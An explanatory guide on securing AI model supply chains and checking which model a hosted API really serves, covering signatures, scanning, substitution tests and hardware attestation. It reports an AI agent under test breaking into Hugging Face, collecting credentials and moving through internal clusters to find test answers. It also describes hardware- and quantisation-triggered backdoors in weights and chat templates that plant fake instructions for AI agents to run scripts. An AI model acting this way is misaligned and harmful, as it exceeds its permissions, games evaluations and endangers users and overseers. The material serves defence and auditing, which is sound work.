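Until they do, a customer should look for a quantised version that the developer has signed, or make its own from the signed original. The software used to make most GGUF files runs on an ordinary processor, so quantising a model this way needs no GPU. The customer should then test the quantised copy, because a malicious developer can design weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. A customer who quantised those weights itself would reproduce the backdoor.

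### Reading the bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, with their versions and usually their hashes. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, an international standard that the Linux Foundation maintains. Both now cover AI, so a bill can also list the base model, the training datasets and their licences.

A bill of materials is mainly useful when somebody announces a flaw. In August 2026, researchers disclosed three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image models, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. That March, attackers had published a malicious release of the gateway software LiteLLM, which according to Hemingway put an estimated 500,000 credentials at risk. A customer with a bill of materials for every container image could have searched for the affected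 versions in minutes, instead of having its engineers inspect each image.

The supplier writes the bill of materials and can leave things out. For container images, the customer can generate its own with a free scanner and compare the two, though scanners often miss code that someone copied in by hand. The customer can't do this for training data, because the weights contain no reliable list of what went into them. The formats also have gaps. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires a publisher to tie a quantised model to its calibration data, the measurements that guide the rounding. When they recalculated the measurements from the same text, 141 of one model's 335 groups of weights came out differently.

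### Scanning the files

The customer should choose safetensors over pickle where it can, for the reason given in the previous section. The safetensors loader also rejects files with extra bytes at the end, which would have ruled out Mir2k's hiding place. But a safetensors model still comes with a chat template, usually in a separate file, and the Diffusers flaws bypassed the setting meant to stop a repository from running its own code. A customer should therefore first load a new model on an isolated machine with no network access or credentials.

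On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two groups, downloaded 2,428 times in total. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the templates in the second group's models inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any AI agent with command-line access.

Five in 3.27 million is reassuring, but it is a minimum, because the scan could find only the tricks it was looking for and Hugging Face may already have removed other malicious models. Ordinary antivirus software would have done worse, because one of the Mir2k files held its program in compressed form, with nothing for a scanner to recognise. Düzgün offers a free tool that finds such hidden data and rebuilds the file without it. Rebuilding changes the file's hash, so the customer would have to add its own signature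 to the clean copy. Most customers would find it simpler to reject the model.

No file scanner can find a backdoor that exists only in the values of the weights.

### Refusing anything unsigned

These checks are of little use if engineers can skip them. Kubernetes can send each request to start a container to an admission controller, a program that can refuse it. The controller looks up the signature for the image's hash and checks that the signer is on the customer's approved list. Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller both do this and are free. They can also require a build record, so that an image signed by the right company but built on someone's laptop won't start.

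Two settings commonly undermine the policy. One lets containers start unchecked when the controller is unavailable, and the other exempts whole sections of the cluster. The customer should try to start a container from an unsigned image in each section and confirm that Kubernetes refuses it.

An admission controller checks images, but serving engines often download the weights after the container has started, so this check can miss them. The customer can package the weights as a signed image, or have the container verify the model's manifest before it loads anything. If the publisher doesn't sign the files, the customer can sign them once they pass the other checks. The policy can then require the customer's own signature on everything.

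### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hubs can be compromised too. From 9 to 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It had been testing their hacking skills, and the agent was apparently looking for the answers to the test.

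Customers needed to know whether the agent had changed any files they might download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted demonstration apps), and said the company had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and ruled out effects on any other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

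That is probably right, because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions and an agent looking for test answers had no obvious reason to alter models. But according to the same timeline, the agent had pivoted towards the company's source-control systems, and Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not rule out that someone had the access to ship one. A more malicious intruder with that access might have done so.

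A customer that had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could check for changes by downloading the model again and comparing the hashes. If the developer had signed the model, the customer could verify the signature even on files it first downloaded during the intrusion, because Hugging Face doesn't hold the developer's signing key. A customer with neither earlier hashes nor a signed model had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

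### Identical weights that behave differently

A valid signature gives no information about how the model behaves. A developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor, whether the developer planted it or never noticed it.

In *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company CertiK connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a modified version of an open-weight Qwen model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on an Apple Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The weights on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hashes, and the model's code contained no test for the type of device.

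The difference came from extremely small numbers. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ should give 2⁻¹²⁹. The A100 got this right in all 4,096 trials, while the Mac returned zero every time. Many values in a model pass through gates, which multiply one number by another, so a gate value of zero blocks the signal. CertiK first trained the model to request the Calculator, then trained a gate to suppress that request. The gate's tiny value survived on the A100, so the suppression worked, but on the Mac it became zero and the request went through. Calculator is harmless, but the agent could have run any command it was permitted to run. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the same technique can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

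Academic researchers had built something similar in June. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) used the small rounding differences that arise because processors add numbers in different orders. The researchers trained one set of changes to the model to amplify those differences into a clear signal of which hardware it was running on, and a second set to act on that signal. Given identical requests, the model was three times as likely to write code with security holes on the target hardware. It scored about the same on two standard benchmarks regardless of hardware, so an auditor using other hardware could easily have approved it.

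In both cases the researchers altered the weights themselves, so a customer that runs a signed model from a developer it trusts is protected from strangers doing the same. The customer should still test the model on the type of GPU and the version of the serving engine it will use in production, and repeat the tests when either changes. Cloud software that adds machines automatically may choose a different GPU when the usual one is scarce, so the customer should restrict the software to GPU types on which the model has been tested. These tests would have a good chance of catching a backdoor like FloatDoor, which needs no special input, but would probably miss one that also requires a secret phrase.

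None of these checks shows that a managed API is running the verified file, because the customer can't see the GPU's memory and so has nothing to hash. The customer must either get evidence from the hardware about what is running or judge the model by its answers.

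## Testing from outside which model is answering

Judging a hosted model by its answers is difficult because even an honest provider can give different answers to the same prompt. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the problem in terms of probabilities. For each prompt *x*, the promised model gives every possible answer *y* a probability, P_promised(*y* | *x*), and the model behind the endpoint gives it a probability, P_served(*y* | *x*). If the provider is honest, the two distributions are equal for every prompt. The customer sees only samples from P_served and has to judge whether they could plausibly have come from P_promised.

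A provider that wants to save money has several options. It can serve a smaller model from the same family, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 instead of the 405-billion one, or a model from another family. It can quantise the promised model, which keeps most of its ability. It can also serve a fine-tuned version, meaning one that has had further training, or add hidden instructions to every prompt. And it can do any of these for only some requests, perhaps when its best machines are busy. If it diverts a share π of them, the customer sees a mixture:

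P_served = (1 − π) × P_promised + π × P_substitute

Testing the answers addresses only the first of the customer's five questions. When Novita's routing error sent requests to MiniMax, the answers presumably came from the right model, so no test in this section would have detected the error.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the insurer asks whether a certain letter is a complaint. The promised model says "yes" 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute 60%. The insurer sends the question *n* times and raises an alarm if too few answers are "yes". It accepts a 1% chance of accusing an honest provider and wants a 90% chance of catching a dishonest one, which statisticians call the test's power. With *p*₀ = 0.7 and *p*₁ = 0.6, it needs about

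*n* = [2.33 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.28 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

answers, where 2.33 and 1.28 are the standard values for 1% and 90%. This comes to 287. An honest provider would average 201 "yes" answers, and the insurer would raise the alarm at 182 or fewer.

If the provider diverts only one request in five to another model, the share of "yes" answers falls from 70% to 68%, and the insurer needs far more answers to detect the change.

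| Share of requests diverted | Rate of "yes" answers | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 287 |
| One in two | 65% | about 1,130 |
| One in five | 68% | about 6,900 |
| One in ten | 69% | about 27,500 |

Halving the share of diverted requests roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. Choosing a better question helps more than sending more requests. If the promised model gives a particular answer 99% of the time and the substitute gives it only 20% of the time, the insurer can detect that one in five requests is being diverted by sending 30 requests and raising an alarm if three or more answers are unexpected. Much of the research on these tests aims to find such questions or to get more information from each answer.

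### Asking the model's name and marking its work

The most obvious test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually name their family and developer correctly, but give reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A dishonest provider can also instruct the model to give a false name, which usually works.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of graded questions, can reveal a swap to a much weaker model but not to a close copy. In the same study, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a copy compressed to 8-bit precision scored 77.84%. A customer would need about 205,000 questions to tell those scores apart within the insurer's error limits, and MMLU has about 14,000. This small loss of accuracy may not matter to the customer, but compression can also change behaviour that MMLU doesn't measure.

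Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style have the same weakness. Earlier researchers reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart and 80% for different sizes of one model. When Cai and colleagues used such programs to separate original models from quantised copies, the programs were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

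If the model has open weights, the customer can run its own copy, or rent a GPU for an afternoon to do so, and compare the two sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect some ten answers to each from the API and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
2. Score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token.
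3. Calculate the average similarity within the API's answers, within the copy's answers, and between the two groups. The MMD is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If the same model wrote everything, it should be close to zero.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, raise the alarm.

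The test needs only the text of the answers. With ten answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% for detecting a range of quantised and watermarked models. It caught almost every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of the swaps between some closely related Llama models.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They flagged 11, some of which differed from Meta's published weights as much as a completely different model would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, though according to the paper the company did not see the results before publication.

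Cai and colleagues had less success with the same statistic. It detected 8-bit compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked for larger models until the provider mixed in answers from the original model. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false positive rate.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets more information from each API call by doing more computation locally. The customer sends 100 different prompts to the API once each, and generates 100 answers to every prompt with its own copy of the model. It uses the copy to score each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens were. If the API runs the same model, its answer to a prompt is equally likely to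 have any rank among the local answers. If the API's answers cluster at one end of the ranking over the 100 prompts, the API differs from the local copy in some way.

This test caught 4-bit copies 39 to 64% of the time, averaged over every share of diverted requests from none to all. It was nearly useless for 8-bit copies, catching them 5 to 13% of the time. It was much better at detecting hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety training, with averages of 86 to 90%. It also did not flag an API merely for leaving out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test, which compares characters by position, flagged that endpoint every time until the researchers put the space back.

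*DiFR* (2025) points out that both methods compare overall distributions and don't reproduce a response from a shared random seed. They can therefore show that an endpoint behaves oddly, but not which model wrote a particular answer.

#### Comparing probabilities

Some APIs return the log probability of each token, which measures how likely the model was to produce it. The customer can run the same text through its own copy of the model and compare the numbers, which should nearly match if the models are the same. A single answer provides dozens of these numbers, so this method needs far fewer requests than tests on text alone. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest software check, sensitive enough to detect quantisation.

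However, they support this only with sample comparisons, not a measured error rate, and they still judge the method not accurate enough. The probabilities also shift a little between GPU types and serving engines, so the customer must decide how much difference to tolerate. Many customers can't use the method at all because their provider doesn't return the token probabilities it needs. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the probabilities of the top 20 candidates for each token, Together returned one, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A provider can also stop returning them to avoid the test.

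### Fingerprints from a model's habits

Other tests look for patterns in the answers that distinguish one model from another, so the customer doesn't need the weights. *LLMmap* (2024) sends questions designed to bring out differences between models, then gives the answers to a trained program that names the most likely model. Eight questions are enough. Its accuracy depends heavily on the conditions. A study of resellers, described below, found it right 96% of the time on endpoints with known models. But when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 suspect models, its first guess at the parent model was right for only five.

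*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, which asks models to produce something random. Models do this badly, and their failures differ from one model to another. From a single request, IRIS ranked a substitute as more suspicious than the genuine model about 99% of the time. It can also estimate what share of requests a provider diverts to another model. *AgentProv* (2026) tests AI agents by offering them several tools that do the same job and recording which they choose.

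#### Mistakes that only one model makes

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking about facts at the edge of its knowledge. Every good model gives the correct height of Everest, so that question can't distinguish between them. If the mountain is too obscure, a model gives a different answer each time. The useful questions are between these extremes, where a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models are less likely to give. In the experiments, models repeated their own earlier answers to such questions 84 to 93% of the time, and other models gave those answers 44 to 79% of the time.

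The auditor first asks the official API to propose questions about obscure numerical facts, and keeps those that get the same answer under several settings. The auditor then asks the official API these questions again and counts how often its answers differ from the stored ones. Finally, the auditor puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and flags it if its answers differ from the stored ones significantly more often than the official API's did.

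The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions, and the official service gave conflicting answers to 1.3% of them. Because the sample is limited, the auditor assumes the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. With that allowance, an endpoint fails at 16 disagreements, or 7%. One reseller's endpoint disagreed on 5.4% of its answers and passed, while another disagreed on 13.4% and failed.

Across 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a provider money or effort, and flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reached a 95% chance of detection when a provider diverted 15 to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22 to 55% to a model in the same class as the original.

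#### Hidden marks in reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a system that hides a mark in these summaries. A trusted auditor secretly assigns each model its own set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in summaries. The auditor later counts those words in a summary and compares the count with the promised model's usual count. The paper reports that SUMMARK reliably detects swaps between model families and sizes, with few false alarms, but works less well when someone rewrites the summaries.

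A customer can't use this method without the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to run the add-on. The method also checks only the summary, so a provider could generate the summary with the promised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

### The audit of shadow APIs

The best-documented cases of apparent substitution involve shadow APIs. These are resellers that offer proprietary models, often in countries the developer doesn't serve, without saying where they get access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

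An audit between September and December 2025 tested eight models on each of three popular resellers, or 24 endpoints in all. Google's own API answered 83.82% of questions in a medical exam correctly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three resellers, which claimed to offer the same model, averaged about 37%. On a legal test, they scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than Google's API. A customer could have detected the gap on the medical exam with about a dozen questions.

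In the LLMmap test, 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right name but were unusually far from the official version. A second test, MMD, agreed with LLMmap in many cases.

LLMmap matched two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small is very unlikely to score that high, so LLMmap probably identified the wrong substitute, and there may have been no substitution. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false-alarm rate for LLMmap on endpoints they controlled, but Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. At the rate Fang and colleagues found, seven or eight failures in 24 would be unsurprising even if every reseller were honest.

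The large drop in accuracy is harder to dismiss, but the resellers may not have substituted another model. All three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed the fingerprint test, so a customer that checked only the model's identity would have approved them. The researchers suggest that the resellers were running the real model but had reduced its reasoning to save money.

Price did not predict quality across the 24 endpoints, although a sample that small could easily hide a modest effect. Fang and colleagues found a clearer pattern within platforms. Seven resellers sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the knowledge test flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at one.

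### When an honest provider fails the test

A model's answers can change even if the model has not been replaced. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers configured for longer inputs, affecting about 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software exclude the most likely next token. Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught the problems. A customer running the tests above might have detected them and wrongly accused Anthropic of swapping models.

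In 2025 Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, published a test that sends the same requests to companies hosting its open-weight model and compares how they call external tools. Some hosts produced many more malformed calls than Moonshot's own service. Moonshot mostly advised these hosts to fix their software, for example by updating the serving engine and enforcing the output format, so they may well have had the right weights and produced the errors by running them badly.

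A provider may also have legitimate reasons to change its service deliberately, such as by moving to new GPUs, processing requests in larger batches, adding a system prompt or adjusting how long the model reasons. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how existing tests respond to such changes in services that run AI coding agents. They served Qwen3.5-27B honestly in nine reasonable configurations. When they switched its reasoning off, the MMD test, the rank-based test and IRIS wrongly flagged the provider in every audit. The knowledge test, which its designers had found robust, did so in 67.5% of audits when it used the model's standard settings for reasoning.

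Collecting more data makes this worse. The answers really do differ, so a larger sample is more likely to reveal the difference, which the tester then wrongly attributes to the model.

| Test | Honest endpoints accused, of 30 (Fang and colleagues) | Substitutions caught, of 60 (the same study) | Settings with acceptable false alarms (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 29 | 60 | 1 of 18 |
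| LLMmap | 19 | 46 | 11 of 18 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 | 7 of 18 |
| Knowledge test | 0 | 60 | 12 of 18 |
| Rank-based test | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 13 |
| AgentProv | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 18 |
| CertClaim | Not tested | Not tested | 18 of 18 |

In both studies, the researchers' own method ranked first, which is a reason for caution about the rankings. But both teams agree that most of these tests flag honest providers far too often once the settings change.

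#### Writing the permitted settings into the claim

CertClaim's answer is to define in advance what counts as honest. The claim names the model and lists the configurations in which the provider may run it, such as reasoning on or off, certain system prompts, or the developer's official 8-bit release. Lu and colleagues call this list a deployment contract. The audit then works as follows:

1. The auditor gives the genuine model coding tasks in every permitted configuration. It records how the model works, including the order in which it inspects, edits and tests files and how many calls it makes, and adds some separate test questions.
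2. It runs similar tasks through the service under test.
3. It compares the service with each configuration in turn, and rejects the claim only if none of them can explain all the evidence.

The last condition matters because a compressed model might work like the genuine model with reasoning on but answer the test questions like the genuine model with reasoning off, and a single deployment of the genuine model can't do both.

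CertClaim caught 97% of substitutes on average at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its average score for ranking substitutes above honest services was 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and no older method exceeded 0.77. The standard for acceptable false alarms was fairly lenient, since a setting with a measured rate of 7.1% still passed. CertClaim was weakest on merged models, which average the promised model's weights with those of a closely related model. It missed many blends of the coding model Devstral with its predecessor.

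Each contract had six to nine configurations, and each configuration needed four to 16 batches of six agent runs, so the auditor has to complete between 144 and 864 runs per contract before the first audit. That much preparation makes more sense for a marketplace or a large buyer than for one small customer. A longer list of permitted settings also makes substitutes harder to catch. A bug like Anthropic's wouldn't be on the list of permitted settings, so a customer should still talk to the provider about a failed audit before accusing it.

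Any customer can still borrow the idea by listing the permitted settings in its contract, next to the clause on numerical precision.

### Providers that recognise a test

A dishonest provider can pass any test it recognises by sending those requests to the real model. Published questions are the easiest to recognise, because the provider can keep a list of them. Repeated prompts also look suspicious, and the MMD test sends the same prompt about ten times. Zhu and colleagues instead use ordinary user prompts and send each one once. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each model and can have another model rephrase them.

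Lu and colleagues tested how well a provider could recognise their audits. Given ten leaked examples, a simple program identified at least 99.6% of audits built from invented coding tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of other traffic. When the tasks came from real issues in the same software projects that other users were asking about, the program identified at most 1.1% of audits, about as many as it would by guessing. A customer should therefore build its tests from its own past requests, with personal data removed, and send them from its normal account at normal times.

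A provider can often evade detection without spotting every test. In one experiment, CertClaim caught a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B every time, but only 15% of the time when the genuine model answered half of the separate test questions. A provider can also send a small random share of all requests to another model without trying to recognise tests, which raises the number of answers needed to detect the switch into the thousands.

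### Closed models have no independent reference

All these tests compare the service with a reference the customer trusts. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the published weights, once the customer has checked their hashes and signature. The MMD test, the knowledge test and CertClaim can instead use the developer's own API as the reference for a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. This works well for checking a reseller if the customer can also buy from the developer directly.

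Comparing a service with the developer's own API doesn't help a customer that wants to check the developer. If OpenAI had served a quantised model to everyone from the first day, the comparison would miss it because the reference would be quantised too. A customer can compare two official routes, such as Claude on Amazon's platform and on Anthropic's, but if they differ, it won't know which is right. Without hardware evidence or a proof supplied by the provider, it can only check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. Gao and colleagues suggest using the API's own earlier answers as the reference for this purpose.

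That is most of what many customers need. The insurer approved a model because it summarised letters well in a trial. The insurer cares more about whether today's service is as good as the one it tried than about whether the weights match the developer's original copy.

### Pinning a version and watching for drift

Many APIs offer both a general model name, which the provider can point at a newer version at any time, and a dated name that should stay fixed. The customer should request the dated name, set the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the reasoning effort explicitly, and store the model name returned with each response. A customer that buys through an aggregator should also specify a single provider. Some APIs also return a code for the server configuration, which is worth storing too because a change in it may explain a change in the answers.

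A dated name is still only a promise, and providers usually remain free to change the hardware and serving engine underneath it. The customer can watch for changes with a modest routine:

1. **Record a baseline.** When it approves the model, the customer runs perhaps 200 graded tasks from its own work and a set of questions with stable answers. It repeats them over several days to learn how much the results normally vary, and keeps the raw answers.
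2. **Test a little, often.** Zhang and colleagues recommend sending a few test questions daily or every few thousand requests, because resellers can change models at any time. The full set of tasks can run weekly, and after any announced change.
3. **Repeat before reacting.** A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate will go off three or four times a year for no reason. If the customer acts only when a second, fresh test also fails, false alarms should come about once in 27 years. The price is that two tests with 90% power each will both catch a real change only 81% of the time.
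4. **Look for an innocent cause.** The customer should first check its own prompts, settings and software. It can then send the same requests to the developer or another provider, and give its own provider the time, request IDs and examples.

Identity tests and graded tasks catch different failures, so the customer should run both. The Gemini resellers passed the identity tests but failed the graded tasks. A quantised copy might fail an identity test and still pass the graded tasks.

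When the developer announces that it will retire a pinned version, the customer should test the replacement while the old version is still available, because afterwards it will have only stored answers to compare with. Keeping a second provider tested and ready also helps, because if the answers get worse, the customer can move its traffic the same day without having to prove why.

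## Checking a provider's hardware attestation, step by step

A customer that tests a model's answers may notice when the service changes, but it won't learn what software handled its prompts or who could read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides evidence about both, because the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded. This record is harder to fake than a promise or a log file because the provider would have to defeat the hardware. The record protects a prompt only if the customer checks it before sending the prompt.

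### How a TEE hides memory from the operator

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the TEE technologies in most cloud servers that offer a TEE, stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory. According to *Encryption & Key Management*, part of the Canadian AI company Cohere's service documentation, the processor encrypts that memory with keys it generates internally and never releases. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The processor also disables debugging features that would let the operator watch the program run.

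A virtual machine protected in this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and it can run ordinary programs, including serving engines such as vLLM. Earlier TEEs such as Intel SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains.

The model's arithmetic happens on a GPU, which is a separate chip, so protecting the CPU isn't enough. NVIDIA's H100 and some later datacentre GPUs have a confidential computing mode, in which the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt and re-encrypts it before sending it to the GPU, which then decrypts it.

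Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two alternatives. In one, only the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) has the decryption key, so the CPU passes along text it can't read and doesn't need its own trusted execution environment (TEE). The other attaches an accelerator without built-in protection to the CPU's TEE, but the accelerator then doesn't sign its own attestation report.

### How the machine measures its software

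When a confidential virtual machine starts, each stage hashes the next one before running it. The machine keeps the results in registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. Adding a component works like this:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. If an operator changes one byte of the kernel, the value changes, and no program that runs later can restore it.

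Intel TDX has five of these registers. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the first, MRTD, covers the virtual firmware that starts the machine. RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 and RTMR2 cover the kernel and operating system, and RTMR3 covers the workload, such as the serving engine and its settings. On Cohere's AMD machines, which run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the processor instead measures a layer of Azure firmware. That firmware then runs a simulated security chip that records everything else, so a customer of those machines relies on Microsoft's firmware as well as AMD's processor.

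Hashing a whole disk at every start would be slow, so Cohere uses a Linux feature called dm-verity. It hashes the disk in blocks and combines the hashes until a single one covers the whole disk. The kernel's start-up command includes that hash, so the machine measures it. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it, and refuses to load a program that someone has altered on the disk.

The measurement may not cover the model's weights if the serving engine downloads them after the measurement is taken. A customer that wants to know which model is running should ask whether the measured software contains the weights' hash and rejects any file that doesn't match it.

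### One check, from random number to prompt

Suppose Calder, the invented inference provider, starts selling a confidential endpoint on Intel machines with NVIDIA GPUs. The insurer runs a small checking program on its own network, and the program does the following before it sends a policyholder's letter:

1. It picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to Calder's machine.
2. The machine returns its public encryption key and two reports, one signed by the CPU and one by the GPU. Both contain the nonce. The CPU's report also contains a hash of the public key.
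3. The program checks both signatures and follows the certificates up to Intel's and NVIDIA's root keys. It also checks the companies' revocation lists, in case one of them has withdrawn a certificate because somebody extracted a chip's key.
4. It checks that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent. Otherwise Calder could replay a report that it recorded before changing the software.
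6. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements it expects from approved software.
7. It hashes the public key it received and compares the result with the hash in the CPU's report.
8. If everything matches, it encrypts the letter so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it, and sends it.

Here is a simplified result with invented values.

| Field | In the reports | Expected | Result |
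|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Lead to Intel's and NVIDIA's root keys, none revoked | Same | Pass |
| CPU firmware | Up to date | Up to date | Pass |
| Debugging, CPU and GPU | Off | Off | Pass |
| Nonce, both reports | 5e07…c1 | 5e07…c1 | Pass |
| Virtual firmware (MRTD) | a81f…30 | a81f…30 | Pass |
| Firmware configuration (RTMR0) | 6c95…e2 | 6c95…e2 | Pass |
| Kernel and system (RTMR1, RTMR2) | 0b6e…d4, 77c3…1a | 0b6e…d4, 77c3…1a | Pass |
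| Serving engine (RTMR3) | f219…88 | f219…88 | Pass |
| GPU firmware | Matches NVIDIA's signed values | Same | Pass |
| Hash of the public key | 44d2…9b | e930…17 | **Fail** |

Every other field passes because the reports are real. An intruder in Calder's gateway forwarded the insurer's nonce to a genuine machine and passed the reports back, but replaced the machine's public key with his own. Without the last check, the insurer would have encrypted the letter with the intruder's key. He could then have read it, encrypted it again for the real machine and returned a normal answer without the insurer noticing.

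The intruder can't correct the hash without getting the CPU to sign a new report. The CPU fills the report's hash field only with data from software inside the TEE, and the approved software supplies its own key. *OpenPcc* uses the same defence but hashes the nonce and the key together. The paper rejects the more familiar solution, a certificate for the machine's key like those that websites use, because the service provider would control the certificate authority. The customer would again be trusting the company it was trying to check.

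Mismatched measurements are probably more common than swapped keys, since any software update changes the measurement. The insurer's program can't tell from a hash whether Calder has fixed a typo or started logging prompts, so it should refuse in either case. When a check fails, the program should stop sending letters rather than fall back to Calder's ordinary endpoint.

Outdated firmware is harder to judge. Cohere shows a warning when its Intel machines run outdated firmware and leaves the customer to read Intel's security advisories. The *OpenPcc* client also accepts outdated firmware. Rejecting every outdated machine could cut the insurer off whenever Intel releases an update. But updates often fix security flaws, so it makes sense to allow a few weeks for each update to be installed, and to reject an outdated machine immediately if the flaw exposes memory.

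The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU answered the nonce, but not that the letter will go to that GPU. The insurer relies on the measured software in the virtual machine to ensure that it does. This software sets up the encrypted link and should refuse any GPU that fails the check.

#### Who does the checking

The customer can pass some of the work to a verification service. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements, both using a proxy program that the customer runs. For AMD machines, the proxy sends its own nonce, checks the CPU's evidence itself, and uses NVIDIA's online service to check the GPU. Engineers call this the background-check model.

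For Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. The machine sends evidence in response to a nonce from Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks the evidence and issues a signed token. The customer's proxy checks the token but never sends the machine a nonce of its own, so it relies on the token expiring within a few minutes.

The passport model is simpler but requires the customer to trust Intel's online service. This adds risk even for a customer that already trusts Intel's processors, because an online service is easier to break into than a chip. Intel can supply evidence that the service itself ran unmodified inside TEEs, and a cautious customer should request it.

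A status badge on the provider's website cannot replace either method. Cohere shows a green shield beside each protected model but warns that the display is not tied to the customer's own connection. The customer should save the reports or tokens that its own program checked. If someone later finds a flaw in a particular version, the customer can use these records to identify which prompts that version handled.

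### Where the reference values come from

If Calder emails the insurer a list of reference values, a match shows only that Calder is running the software it chose. Somebody still has to read the source code and rebuild the program from it, so Calder needs to publish the code and make the build reproducible. Calder should also record each release in a public log, so that it can't quietly give one customer different values.

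Cohere publishes its reference values in a public repository called Integritee and signs each release with Sigstore. The proxy for AMD machines downloads new releases and installs those with a valid signature. This keeps the service running through updates, but the customer accepts whatever Cohere publishes. Cohere can't secretly switch to software that logs prompts, but it could do so openly, and customers might not notice if nobody read the code. A customer with very sensitive data should have someone review each release before its own systems accept it, even if that sometimes interrupts the service.

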